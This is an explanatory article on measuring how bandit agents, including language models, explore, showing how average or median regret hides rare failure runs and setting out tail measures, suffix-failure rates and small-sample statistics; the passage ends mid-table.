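# Judging how learned agents explore: why average regret hides rare failures, and what to measure instead

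## Bandit problems, regret, and what an average over runs leaves out

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average rewards it does not know. In each round it receives a reward from the arm it picks, but does not learn what the other arms would have given. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but have different payoffs. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the examples of a news site that picks a headline for each visitor and counts clicks, and a doctor who picks a treatment for each new patient. Medical trials were the original application. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) lists current uses in recommendation, online advertising, adaptive experiments, and choices inside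 language-model systems, such as which model or tool to call.

To find the best arm, an agent has to try arms that may turn out to be worse (exploration). In those rounds, it gives up the reward it could have had by picking the arm that looks best so far (exploitation). An agent that stops exploring too early may settle on a bad arm. Since it sees rewards only from the arm it picks, it may never get the evidence that would correct the mistake.

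Designers have written many explicit rules for this trade-off. Researchers now also test agents that learn how to explore through training. Some are neural networks trained on bandit tasks, and others are language models that read the history of their own choices in a prompt. All of them are usually judged by cumulative reward, or by the shortfall from the best possible reward, averaged over many runs. Cassel et al., in *MAB Beyond Cumulative Objective*, describe long-run average reward as the most common criterion in the literature. An agent can do well on such an average even if a small share of its runs fail almost completely.

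### Instances, runs and regret

A basic bandit problem has K arms and a horizon of T rounds. Each arm a has a reward distribution with mean μ(a), fixed across rounds. In the simplest case every reward is 0 or 1, and μ(a) is the probability of a 1. An instance is a set of reward distributions, one for each arm. A run is one play through all T rounds of an instance; papers also call it an episode, replicate or rollout. The gap of an arm is the best arm's mean minus that arm's mean.

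Regret measures what an agent loses by not always picking the best arm. If a_t is the arm that the agent picks in round t, and μ* is the best arm's mean, then

$$R(T) = \mu^{*} \cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

Equivalently, we can calculate regret by multiplying the number of times the agent picked each arm by that arm's gap, then adding up the results. Suppose two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, so the worse arm has a gap of 0.2. Each pick of the worse arm adds 0.2 to the regret, so the regret of a 1,000-round run can't exceed 200.

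The formula uses the arms' mean rewards, not the rewards the agent received, so a lucky streak of payouts does not lower a run's regret. Regret is still random because the agent's choices depend on the rewards it has seen. Slivkins distinguishes realised regret, R(T), from expected regret, the average of R(T) over all the ways a run could go. Much of the literature uses "regret" to mean expected regret. Expected regret is a single number, so variance and tails have to be measured from realised regret.

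### Four standard agents

A greedy agent tries each arm once, then always picks the arm with the highest average so far. On the two-armed instance, the better arm gives a reward of 0 on its first try with probability 0.4, and the worse arm gives a reward of 1 on its first try with probability 0.4. Both happen in 16% of runs. The better arm's average is then 0 and the worse arm's average stays above 0, so the agent never picks the better arm again. Other sequences of rewards can have the same result, so 16% is a lower bound. As *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) explains, this is why the greedy agent's expected regret generally grows in proportion to T. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) call a run a suffix failure if the agent never picks the best arm again after a given round. They add that such failures can happen no matter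 how many samples of each arm the greedy agent starts with.

Epsilon-greedy fixes this by picking an arm at random with probability ε and otherwise acting greedily. It will always return to a neglected arm eventually, but the random picks also add regret. With ε fixed at 0.1 on the two-armed instance, random picks of the worse arm add an average of 0.01 regret per round, or 10 over 1,000 rounds, and this rate never declines. Shrinking ε over time slows the growth. Slivkins gives a schedule under which expected regret grows roughly as T to the power 2/3. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) reports a faster-shrinking schedule under which it grows only as log T, but that schedule requires a positive lower bound on the smallest gap, which an agent would not normally know.

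UCB, short for Upper Confidence Bound, directs its exploration at arms it knows little about. It tries each arm once and then picks the arm with the highest index:

$$\mathrm{UCB}_t(a) = \bar{\mu}_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log T}{n_t(a)}}$$

The first term is the arm's average reward so far. The second is a bonus that shrinks with n_t(a), the number of times the agent has picked the arm. For T = 1,000, the bonus is about 3.7 after one pick and 0.37 after a hundred. An arm that gave no reward on its first pick still has an index of about 3.7, so the agent soon picks it again.

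Slivkins proves a guarantee for this rule. With probability at least 1 − 2/T², every arm's average stays within its bonus of the true mean in every round. In that case, the best arm's index is never below μ*, so the agent can pick a worse arm only if that arm's index is at least μ*. A worse arm's index is at most its true mean plus twice its bonus, so the agent picks it only while twice the bonus is at least as large as the gap. This limits the agent to about 8 log T / gap² picks of that arm. For a gap of 0.2 and T = 1,000, the limit is about 1,380 picks, which is more than the number of rounds, so the guarantee gives no useful limit. At T = 10,000, it is about 1,840 picks, or a regret of about 370 out of a possible 2,000. The bound is conservative, and in their experiments Krishnamurthy and colleagues use a much smaller bonus, the square root of 1/n_t(a), because it tends to work better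 in practice.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, uses random draws to explore. The agent starts with a prior, a distribution over what each arm's mean reward might be, and updates it after every reward. In each round it draws one possible mean for each arm from the current distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. If the prior is uniform between 0 and 1, an arm that has been tried once and failed still produces a draw above 0.5 a quarter of the time. As evidence builds up, the draws settle near the true means and the agent explores less. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that the first proof of logarithmic regret for this method came only in 2012.

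### Two agents with almost the same average

Suppose two agents play the two-armed instance for 1,000 rounds. Agent A picks the worse arm 100 times in every run, so its regret is always 20. Agent B picks the worse arm only 50 times in 95% of runs, for a regret of 10. In the other 5%, it tries the better arm once and never picks it again, for a regret of about 200.

B's average regret is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 200 = 19.5, and A's is 20. B's median is also lower, at 10 compared with 20 for A, so a benchmark that reports either the average or the median ranks B first.

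The failures are one run in twenty, but they contribute 10 of B's average regret of 19.5. But B's quick successes offset them, and the average doesn't show that B has two very different kinds of run. The median would be the same whatever regret the failed runs had, as long as it was above 10.

### Luck, instances and training

Regret figures can differ for three reasons. Within a run, the rewards are random, and the agent's own choices may be too. Problem instances also differ, since some have smaller gaps or more arms. For a learned agent, repeating the same training method with a different random seed can produce an agent that explores differently.

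An average over runs of one agent on one instance combines only differences due to luck. Benchmarks usually average over instances as well, and if they pool several trained copies of an agent, the average also combines differences between copies. B's failures could then have quite different causes and still produce the same score. The table assumes twenty instances and twenty trained copies, with an equal number of runs for each pairing.

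| Where B's failures fall | Overall average regret | Average on the worst instance | Average of the worst copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of runs, on every instance and with every copy | 19.5 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Every run on one instance | 19.5 | 200 | 19.5 |
| Every run of one copy | 19.5 | 19.5 | 200 |

The right response to the failures depends on their cause. If one copy of the agent is faulty, the user can discard it after testing. If one instance causes the trouble, the user can keep the agent away from similar problems, provided they can be recognised beforehand. If the failures are due to chance, only changing how the agent explores will help.

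Chan and colleagues (2019) separate two of these sources in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* by measuring spread and worst-case performance both across training runs and across repeated rollouts of a single trained agent. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) build on this distinction in *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence*.

Theorists often score an agent on its worst instance instead of averaging over instances. Lattimore and Szepesvari (2017), in *Bandit Algorithms*, point out that an agent with the best expected reward on one instance can do very poorly on another, which a worst-instance score exposes. Slivkins describes drawbacks to both approaches. A worst-case guarantee may be too pessimistic if the bad instances almost never occur, or too optimistic if real problems fall outside the assumed class. An average over instances needs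 a distribution to draw them from, and the true one may be unknown. A worst-instance score also hides differences in luck between runs, because the score for each instance is still an average over runs. In the first row of the table, the worst instance looks the same as all the others.

### Variance, quantiles, tail probability and CVaR

Regret is a loss, so its bad tail is the upper one. (For reward the bad tail is the lower one, and papers that measure reward define the same quantities at that end.) Four measures describe how regret spreads over runs:

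- Variance is the average squared distance of regret from its mean. The standard deviation is its square root.
- The q-quantile is the smallest level that at least a share q of runs do not exceed. The median is the 50% quantile.
- Tail probability is the chance that regret exceeds a stated level.
- CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average regret over the worst stated share of runs.

| Measure of regret at T = 1,000 | Agent A | Agent B |
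|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20 | 19.5 |
| Median | 20 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 41 |
| 95% quantile | 20 | 10 |
| 99% quantile | 20 | 200 |
| Chance of regret above 100 | 0% | 5% |
| CVaR, worst 5% of runs | 20 | 200 |
| CVaR, worst 10% of runs | 20 | 105 |

The 95% quantile looks like a measure of bad cases, but it favours B by a factor of two because B's failures lie just beyond it. The 99% quantile jumps to 200. Quantiles can mislead like this whenever the failure rate is close to the cut-off. CVaR changes more gradually because it averages over everything beyond the cut-off. Widening the average from the worst 5% of runs to the worst 10% adds an equal number of good runs and brings B's figure down to 105. Tail probability is the easiest to interpret, but it requires choosing a level. The choice hardly matters in this example, since any level from 10 up to just under 200 gives 5% for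 B.

Standard deviation shows that B's regret varies widely between runs, but not whether the rare runs are better or worse than the others. An agent with a regret of 200 in 95% of runs and 10 in the rest would be far worse than B but have the same standard deviation of 41. All of these figures also assume that the rates are known exactly, but a short test may not include any failed runs.

### The same agents over a longer horizon

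B's narrow win on the mean depends on the horizon T. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2023) describes results in which the typical regret of both UCB and Thompson sampling grows in proportion to log T. Suppose the regret of A's runs and B's successful runs grows this way. A run that has locked onto the worse arm loses 0.2 in every round, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

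| Horizon | A's mean regret | B's mean regret | Regret of a failed B run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 19.5 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 27 | 113 | 2,000 |

At 100 rounds B looks nearly twice as good as A, because a failed run has not yet accumulated much regret. B falls behind at about 1,060 rounds, and by 10,000 rounds its mean regret is more than four times A's. If an agent fails at a constant rate, a long enough test will reveal the failures in the mean, without a separate measure of the tail.

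This does not work if the failure rate falls as the horizon grows. If B failed in 5% of runs at T = 1,000 and 0.5% at T = 10,000, the failed runs would add 10 to the mean regret at both horizons, even though each failed run would have ten times as much regret at the longer one.

### When the mean is the right measure

By default, Lattimore and Szepesvari prefer the agent with the larger expected reward, and there is a good case for doing so. Suppose a news site runs 10,000 headline tests with 1,000 visitors each and cares only about total clicks. Agent A loses 200,000 clicks across all the tests. Agent B loses 195,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4,100 if the runs fail independently. B loses fewer clicks than A about 89% of the time, and with more tests it would be nearly certain to. The site can ignore the tail here because the mean already includes the clicks lost in failed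 runs.

This argument depends on failures being independent across tests. If B's failures come from training, and the site uses one trained copy for all 10,000 tests, the site loses 100,000 clicks with probability 95% and 2 million with probability 5%. The mean loss is still 195,000, but the failures no longer average out across tests. The test must also run for as many rounds as the agent will in use, because a mean measured over 100 rounds is a poor guide to an agent that will run for 10,000 rounds.

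Other users will run the agent only once, or will mind one loss of 200 more than ten losses of 20. Lattimore and Szepesvari accept that a risk-sensitive user may prefer the agent with the lower expected reward. Such a user can average a power of regret, such as its square, instead of regret itself. Fan and Glynn connect this objective with aversion to high regret. At T = 1,000, the average squared regret is 400 for A and 2,095 for B.

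## Language models on a five-armed bandit: good median reward, failed exploration

Agent B in the example above fails in one run out of twenty. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested language models on a bandit problem in 2024, some of them failed in half their runs or more, yet had a higher median reward than UCB. Later studies still use the statistics the team devised to detect these failures.

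The team tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and Llama 2 from Meta, with no extra training. In the main instance, the best of five arms gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4, a gap of 0.2. In each round, the model received a prompt containing a description of the problem, the horizon (T = 100 in the main experiments) and the history of its choices and rewards, then chose an arm.

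The prompts differed in five ways, which makes 32 designs:

- The arms were either coloured buttons or advertisements.
- The wording was either neutral or hinted at exploration, for example by telling the model that it was a bandit algorithm.
- The history was either a raw list of rounds or a summary with each arm's number of picks and average reward.
- The model had to name either one arm or a probability for each arm, from which the experimenters then drew.
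- The model either answered at once or first reasoned in writing (chain of thought).

The team also varied temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. They ran each combination of prompt and temperature 20 times with GPT-3.5 and 10 times with Llama 2. GPT-4 was slower and more expensive, so they ran only ten combinations, 10 times each. They ran UCB, Thompson sampling and the greedy agent 1,000 times each.

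### Why reward could not rank the prompts

Krishnamurthy and colleagues report reward on a scale where an agent that never picks the best arm averages 0 and one that always picks it averages 1. Payouts are random, so the scores of 100-round runs with identical choices vary with a standard deviation of about 0.24. The median of ten such runs has a standard error of about 0.1, so two prompts whose medians differ by 0.15 may be equally good.

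Regret leaves out the luck in payouts, but average regret would still not separate good agents from bad ones after only 100 rounds. An agent that picks the best arm in every round of half its runs, and never picks it in the other half, has an average regret of 10. UCB's median reward in this experiment corresponds to a regret of about 9, because UCB spends many of its first 100 rounds trying the other arms.

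Longer tests would help, but every round of every run requires one query to the model, and the GPT-4 experiments alone took about 50,000. The team therefore used statistics about the agent's choices in short tests as evidence of how it would do in long ones.

### Suffix failures, MinFrac and GreedyFrac

SuffFail(t, R) is 1 if run R is a suffix failure counted from round t, and 0 otherwise. Averaging over N runs gives the suffix-failure rate:

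$$\mathrm{SuffFailFreq}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{R=1}^{N} \mathrm{SuffFail}(t,R)$$

Usually, t is T/2. With T = 100, a run counts as a failure if the agent never picks the best arm from round 50 onwards.

MinFrac looks for the opposite fault, an agent that never settles. Let f_a(t, R) be the share of the first t rounds in which the agent picked arm a. MinFrac takes the smallest of these shares in each run and averages it over runs. The smallest share can't exceed 1/K, so the team multiplies by the number of arms to get a scale from 0 to 1:

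$$K \cdot \mathrm{MinFrac}(t) = \frac{K}{N}\sum_{R=1}^{N} \min_a f_a(t,R)$$

If the least-used of five arms gets 4 picks in 100 rounds, the value for that run is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2. The team calls it a uniform-like failure when the value stays well above the values for UCB and Thompson sampling and doesn't fall as the run goes on.

GreedyFrac is the share of rounds in which the agent picks an arm with the highest average reward so far, again averaged over runs. It is 1 for the greedy agent.

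### Ten GPT-4 configurations on the same instance

The basic prompt in the table uses buttons, neutral wording, a raw history, a single-arm answer, no chain of thought and temperature 0. The other rows list only their differences from the basic prompt. Suffix failures are measured from round 50 onward.

| Agent | Median reward | Suffix failures | K × MinFrac | GreedyFrac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 | 0.76 |
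| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Greedy | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Basic, temperature 1 | 0.70 | 40% | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Basic, answer as probabilities | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Basic + chain of thought | 0.35 | 50% | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| Basic + summarised history | 0.60 | 60% | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| Basic + hint | 0.45 | 70% | 0.05 | 0.59 |
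| Hint, summary and chain of thought | 0.68 | 30% | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| The same three, temperature 1 | 0.28 | 20% | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| The same three, answer as probabilities | 0.37 | 0% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| The same three + second reminder to reason | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 | 0.69 |

Four GPT-4 configurations have a higher median reward than UCB, but they fail in 30% to 60% of their runs. The team considers only the configuration in the last row successful. Its median reward of 0.47 equals Thompson sampling's but ranks only fifth of the ten.

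The median reward can be good even when exploration often fails, because the runs fall into two groups. For the basic prompt, a histogram of how often GPT-4 picked the best arm in each run has one peak near zero and another near 100%. A run that happens to settle on the best arm early scores better than a typical UCB run because it explores very little. When about half the runs fail, the median lies near the boundary between the two groups, so one or two lucky runs can raise it.

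The team then ran the basic prompt 20 times with a horizon of 500 rounds. More than 60% of the runs picked the best arm only a few times, and average reward now fell well below that of UCB and Thompson sampling, much as Agent B fell behind Agent A over a longer horizon. The prompt states the horizon, so these runs differed from the 100-round runs in prompt as well as length, but GPT-4 didn't explore more when it had more rounds in which to benefit.

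The team ran the successful prompt 40 times for 200 rounds each and compared it with a version that gave the raw history instead of a summary. The raw-history version had a higher median reward (0.65 versus 0.54) but more suffix failures (12% of runs versus 3%). The greedy agent also had a higher median reward than the successful prompt, at 0.60, but 47% of its runs were suffix failures. The successful prompt's 3% is a single run out of 40, so its true failure rate could be several times higher.

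GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4. Every Llama 2 configuration failed in at least half its runs.

### Agents that avoid suffix failures by never settling

Two other GPT-4 configurations in the table, which asked the model for probabilities over the arms instead of a single arm, had no suffix failures. But their median rewards were only 0.33 and 0.37, and their MinFrac was well above Thompson sampling's 0.28. In longer tests of 200 rounds, the one with the basic prompt earned much less reward than UCB and Thompson sampling, and its MinFrac stayed level while theirs fell. GPT-3.5 had the same problem with a hint, a raw history and temperature 1. It had no suffix failures, but its MinFrac was 0.66 and its median reward was 0.25.

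An agent that ignores all rewards and picks one of five arms at random would do even better on suffix failures. The chance that it never picks the best arm in the last 51 rounds is 0.8 to the power 51, or about 1 in 90,000. But its expected reward on the rescaled axis is 0.2. A low suffix-failure rate is a good sign only if the agent also concentrates on the better arms, so the team plots every configuration on both measures.

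GreedyFrac is less useful for telling good agents from bad ones. With the basic prompt, the agent picked the arm with the highest average reward in 52% of rounds, less often than UCB or Thompson sampling, yet half its runs failed. Traces of individual runs show it staying with one arm for long stretches. With a summarised history, GPT-4 was greedy in 99% of rounds and also failed often, so frequent failures can come from quite different behaviour.

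### Limits of the suffix-failure rate

To count suffix failures, the tester must know which arm is best, which is easy in a simulation but usually impossible in a real headline test. The tester can compute MinFrac and GreedyFrac from the record of choices and rewards alone. The suffix-failure rate also ignores how much worse the other arms are. An agent that abandons the best arm for a second-best arm that is worse by 0.01 still counts as a failure, though it loses very little.

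The rate also depends on the cut-off round t. It can only rise as t moves later, because a run that never picks the best arm from round 50 on also never picks it from round 80 on. At t = T, the rate counts every run whose last pick was another arm. With the usual choice of t = T/2, a run counts as a failure only if it avoids the best arm for the last 51 rounds when T = 100, or the last 251 when T = 500, so rates from tests of different lengths are not directly comparable.

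A run doesn't count as a failure if the agent picks the best arm even once after round 50. Suppose an agent has settled on a worse arm but picks at random in 10% of rounds. It will pick the best arm by chance in 2% of rounds, and at least once after round 50 in 64% of its runs. The failure rate would miss these runs even if the agent went straight back to the worse arm.

A suffix failure does not prove that the agent has permanently abandoned the best arm. Thompson sampling always has some chance of returning to a neglected arm, yet 1% of its 100-round runs count as failures. At 200 rounds, the failure rate is zero after rounding. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call the statistic suggestive of long-term failure and rely on the 500-round run to support that interpretation.

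An agent can also pass a test on an easy instance even if it would fail on a harder one. On an instance with four arms and a gap of 0.5, which is easier than the five-armed one, the greedy agent failed in 19% of runs but had a median reward of 0.92, higher than UCB's 0.88. Most GPT-4 configurations had no suffix failures there, but each had only three runs. They behaved much like the greedy agent, which needs little exploration when the gap is this large.

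### Delegating to one of two peers

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) found a two-peaked distribution of choices in newer models. In their experiment, a language model repeatedly passes a simple arithmetic question to one of two simulated peers, which answer correctly with fixed probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. Before each choice, the model sees how often it has asked each peer and how often that peer was right. The prompt also includes a note that a peer with few attempts may be underexplored.

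The team ran Qwen2.5-7B (a small open model from Alibaba), GPT-4 and GPT-5 for 30 runs of 50 rounds each. In a large share of runs, all three models picked the better peer either almost every time or almost never, while the distribution of UCB's runs had a single peak. GPT-5's choices were somewhat more spread out in several settings. The GPT-4 and GPT-5 results are histograms without failure rates, so they can't be compared with the percentages in the table above.

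Fifty rounds are also too few to show reliably which peer is better. If an agent asks each peer 25 times, the difference between their observed success rates has a standard deviation of 0.14, which is larger than the true gap of 0.1. The worse peer will look better in roughly a quarter of runs. Reducing this to 5% would take about 265 rounds, split evenly. Some runs would therefore land at the wrong end of the histogram even if the agent tested both peers carefully before committing.

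Early commitment also loses few correct answers here. Choosing one peer at random and staying with it loses 2.5 correct answers per run on average, and 5 at most. The team's version of UCB has an exploration bonus of about 0.4 after 25 picks of each peer, four times the gap between their success rates, so it keeps picking both. If the observed success rates matched the true ones, it would pick the better peer about 31 times and lose 1.9 correct answers. The histograms do show that the models commit early, since two peaks appeared even when both peers had a success rate of 0.5, but committing early loses no correct answers in that case.

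The results for Qwen2.5-7B with peers of accuracy 0.1 and 0.5 are stronger evidence of harm. In many runs, the model still gave nearly all its questions to the worse peer, which loses about 20 correct answers over 50 rounds.

### Is the trouble in the arithmetic or the strategy?

The prompt that worked for GPT-4 summarized each arm's results, which suggests that part of the problem is keeping track of the history. Choi and colleagues tested this more directly with Qwen2.5-7B and peers at 0.6 and 0.4. They counted a run as locked in if the model chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds. Unlike a suffix failure, lock-in can include occasional picks of the better option.

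| Who does what | Runs locked in on the worse peer | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides from the history | 50.0% | 20.0 |
| Model receives the UCB formula and calculates | 23.3% | 13.5 |
| Program calculates UCB scores, model chooses | 0.0% | 9.9 |
| UCB chooses without the model | 0.0% | 9.8 |

The model did almost exactly as well as UCB when it was given the scores, but it still failed often when given only the formula, so at least some of the remaining failures came from mistakes in calculating the scores. A regret of 20.0 at a gap of 0.2 means an average of 100 picks of the worse peer, so these runs were longer than the 50-round ones and lock-in could add more regret.

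Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploration and exploitation separately. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were the most promising at exploitation. Tools and summaries helped the other models on medium-difficulty tasks, but every model still did worse than a simple linear regression. The models were more useful for exploration when there were very many options with meaningful descriptions, unlike the five coloured buttons in the bandit task, because they could suggest good candidates to try.

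The cause is harder to find from single decisions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and the standard algorithms histories of 30 rounds and recorded the next choice. UCB picked the least-tried arm 46% of the time after random histories but only 9% of the time after histories UCB had produced. Two GPT-3.5 configurations that failed over full runs were within the algorithms' normal range on this test.

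### Adding randomness

Raising the temperature is an easy way to make a model vary its choices. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) tried this in *DORA Explorer* with Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, over 500 rounds. They ran each language-model method 20 times and each standard algorithm 1,000 times.

| Method | Suffix failures | Share of picks on best arm | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 90% | 0.10 | 90.0 |
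| Temperature 1 | 85% | 0.13 | 86.9 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0% | 0.68 | 34.6 |
| DORA | 0% | 0.70 | 28.7 |
| Greedy | 46.5% | 0.52 | 48.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 0% | 0.74 | 25.7 |
| UCB | 1.1% | 0.82 | 17.6 |

The figures for temperature 0 are consistent with the model picking the best arm in every round of two runs and never in the other 18. This is worse than the greedy agent, which tries every arm once. Average regret shows the failures clearly at this horizon, where UCB's regret is about a third of the greedy agent's.

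DORA is Gurjar and colleagues' own method. The model proposes a list of possible actions, and a program scores each one by how confidently and evenly the model generates its words. The program then draws an action at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. In the bandit test, a setting starts at 0, where every candidate is equally likely, and rises on a fixed schedule until the program nearly always picks the highest-scoring one. The early exploration comes from this schedule, and the model needs no further training. Neither DORA nor temperature 1.5 had any suffix failures, so that measure can't separate them. DORA's regret was lower by 6, but with 20 runs each, that difference may be due to chance.

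### Labels, maps and noisy measurements

Neutral labels may make recent models look more dependable than they are. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) named three arms with either random strings or words that suggested a ranking. It reports regret on a scale where 1 means always picking the worst arm. With random names, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a regret of 0.15, the same as UCB. In a clothing-recommendation task where plausible item descriptions pointed to the wrong arm, its regret rose to 0.56. Qwen3-32B's regret rose from 0.16 to 0.90 in the same task when the worst arm was named "Highest" and the best "Lowest".

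The rewards in these results had no noise, so trying each arm once was enough to find the best one. Matching UCB in that setting is little evidence of how an agent would respond to an unlucky first reward. The scores are also averages over ten runs, so a regret of 0.56 could mean that every run was mediocre or that about half failed completely. A suffix-failure rate would distinguish these cases.

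Outside bandits, there is often no single best option, so we can't count how often an agent chooses it. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that judges each move by what the agent has already seen. The agent walks over a grid to find and complete tasks, some of which depend on others. If no known task is ready, it should head for an unvisited cell. If the final task is ready, it should go there. Otherwise, either exploring or going to a known task that is ready can be reasonable.

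A move counts as an error if it brings the agent no closer to any useful cell. Under that rule alone, an agent could move back and forth between two equally good targets forever without making an error, so the team adds a staleness score. The score counts closed loops, plus any passages and visits to a cell beyond the second, since the last sign of progress. When several targets are available, a move that raises the score is an error even if it brings the agent closer to one of them. The team attributes the error to exploration, exploitation or both, depending on what the agent should have been doing.

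Across 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the logarithm of the exploration-error rate accounted for 95% of the variation in success rates, and exploitation errors for less than 1%. This is partly because an agent can't finish the task without first finding the goal. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, but Gemini kept visiting new cells late in a run, while Claude tended to head straight for known targets. An external record of the map and tasks raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 63% to 93%, much as summaries helped GPT-4 on the bandit.

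Park and colleagues' measure can't be applied directly to bandits, because trying an arm again gives a new random reward that may correct a false impression, whereas revisiting an empty cell teaches the agent nothing. They also ran each experiment with only three random seeds and note that runs of the same model can differ substantially, so rare failures could go unnoticed here too.

*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, October 2026) focuses on the value of a second try. Five language models had to find a good candidate using a fixed budget of noisy laboratory measurements, simulated from known true values. Three spent most of the budget re-testing candidates they had already measured. On an artificial data set, a fourth relied on single readings, which is how a greedy agent gets stuck on an option with a lucky first reward. Every model's final pick on that data set was worse than that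 of a basic scripted strategy. Giving the models a list of untried candidates reduced the excess re-testing, and on real protein data it led two of them to choose much better candidates.

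## Counting failures that are too rare for a short test

Many of the language-model tests above had only ten or twenty runs per agent, and several ended without a failure, which is weak evidence of reliability. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that n runs include no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Agent B, which fails in 5% of runs, gets through ten runs without a failure 60% of the time, and through twenty runs 36% of the time. At a failure rate of 1%, it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and at 0.1% it takes about 3,000.

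The average is no more dependable in a short test. B's measured average regret over 20 runs is 10 in 36% of tests, 19.5 in 38%, and 29 or more in the other 26%. A's is always 20, so B can look twice as good as A or much worse, depending on luck.

### The upper limit after zero failures

Testers usually have the opposite problem: they know the result and want the failure rate. Suppose n runs include no failures. A 95% upper limit is the failure rate p_u at which this result would still have a 5% chance:

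$$(1-p_u)^n = 0.05, \qquad p_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this formula for early medical trials, which often have few patients and no adverse events, and also use it to choose a trial's size. For example, up to 31% of patients who receive initial doses of the cancer drug cisplatin permanently lose some hearing. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

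For 95% confidence, 3/n is a good approximation once n is above about 30. The table includes n = 64 because a comparison of trained agents, described below, used 64 runs.

| Runs | Chance of no failure if 5% fail | Chance of no failure if 1% fail | Upper limit after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 26% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 14% |
| 64 | 4% | 53% | 4.6% |
| 300 | under 0.01% | 5% | 1.0% |

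Three of the GPT-4 configurations that Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested had no suffix failures in ten runs, so their true failure rates could be as high as 26%. The one that explored successfully later failed once in 40 longer runs, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 11%.

These limits assume that the runs are independent. If failures come from faulty training, a thousand runs of one trained copy are only one observation of the training method. If one copy is tested and found to be good, the upper limit on the share of faulty copies is 95%.

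### Comparing two failure counts

Suppose one agent fails in 3 of 64 runs and another in 10 of 64. Fisher's exact test takes the 13 failures as given and calculates how often a random split between the two agents would be at least this uneven. The probability is 7.6%, so the difference could be due to chance. If one agent has no failures in 64 runs, the other needs at least six for this probability to fall below the usual threshold of 5%. For the two GPT-4 prompts that failed in 5 and 1 of their 40 runs each, the probability is 20%, so those runs alone don't show that one prompt is more reliable.

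Testers can often learn more from the same number of runs by pairing them. In a simulated bandit, the tester can list each arm's rewards in advance and use the same lists for both agents, so that an agent's first pick of an arm gives the same reward whichever agent makes it. Suppose both agents fail on 2 of the 64 sets of lists, the first agent alone fails on 1, and the second alone fails on 8. The totals are still 3 and 10, but the agents differ on only nine sets. If they were equally reliable, each of those nine failures would be equally likely to belong to either agent, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would have a probability of 3.9%. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The more common chi-squared approximation gives 2.0%, which overstates the evidence because the counts are so small. Pairing helps only if the same unlucky rewards tend to make both agents fail.

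Paired seeds still have to be numerous and freshly drawn. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) argue that agreeing on a fixed set of seeds doesn't solve the problem. Those seeds may favour one algorithm, and the results don't show how an algorithm would do with others. Calculations on graphics processors can also vary when the seed is the same.

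The team also advises against significance tests, because readers tend to take "not significant" as proof that there is no difference. In the unpaired example, those readers would treat 3 failures and 10 failures as equal. The team recommends reporting the size of the difference with a confidence interval instead.

### Quantiles and CVaR from a few runs

The bootstrap is a common way to calculate an interval for a quantile. The tester draws n runs at random from the n observed runs, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all, and calculates the quantile of this sample. They repeat this thousands of times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

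Resampling works poorly in the tail because no resample can contain a regret larger than the largest one observed. If B has no failures in 20 runs, its 99% quantile is 10 in every resample, so both ends of the interval are 10, even though the true quantile is 200.

The largest observed regret is a safer upper limit. It falls below the true 95% quantile only if all n runs do, which has a probability of at most 0.95^n. A tester therefore needs at least 59 runs to be 95% confident in this limit for the 95% quantile, and at least 299 for the 99% quantile.

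CVaR is harder still to estimate, because it depends on how large the worst losses are. The worst 5% of 64 runs is about three runs. B's true CVaR at this level is 200, but an estimate from its three worst runs depends on how many failures happened to occur:

| Failures in 64 runs | Probability | Average regret of the three worst runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 10 |
| 1 | 13% | 73 |
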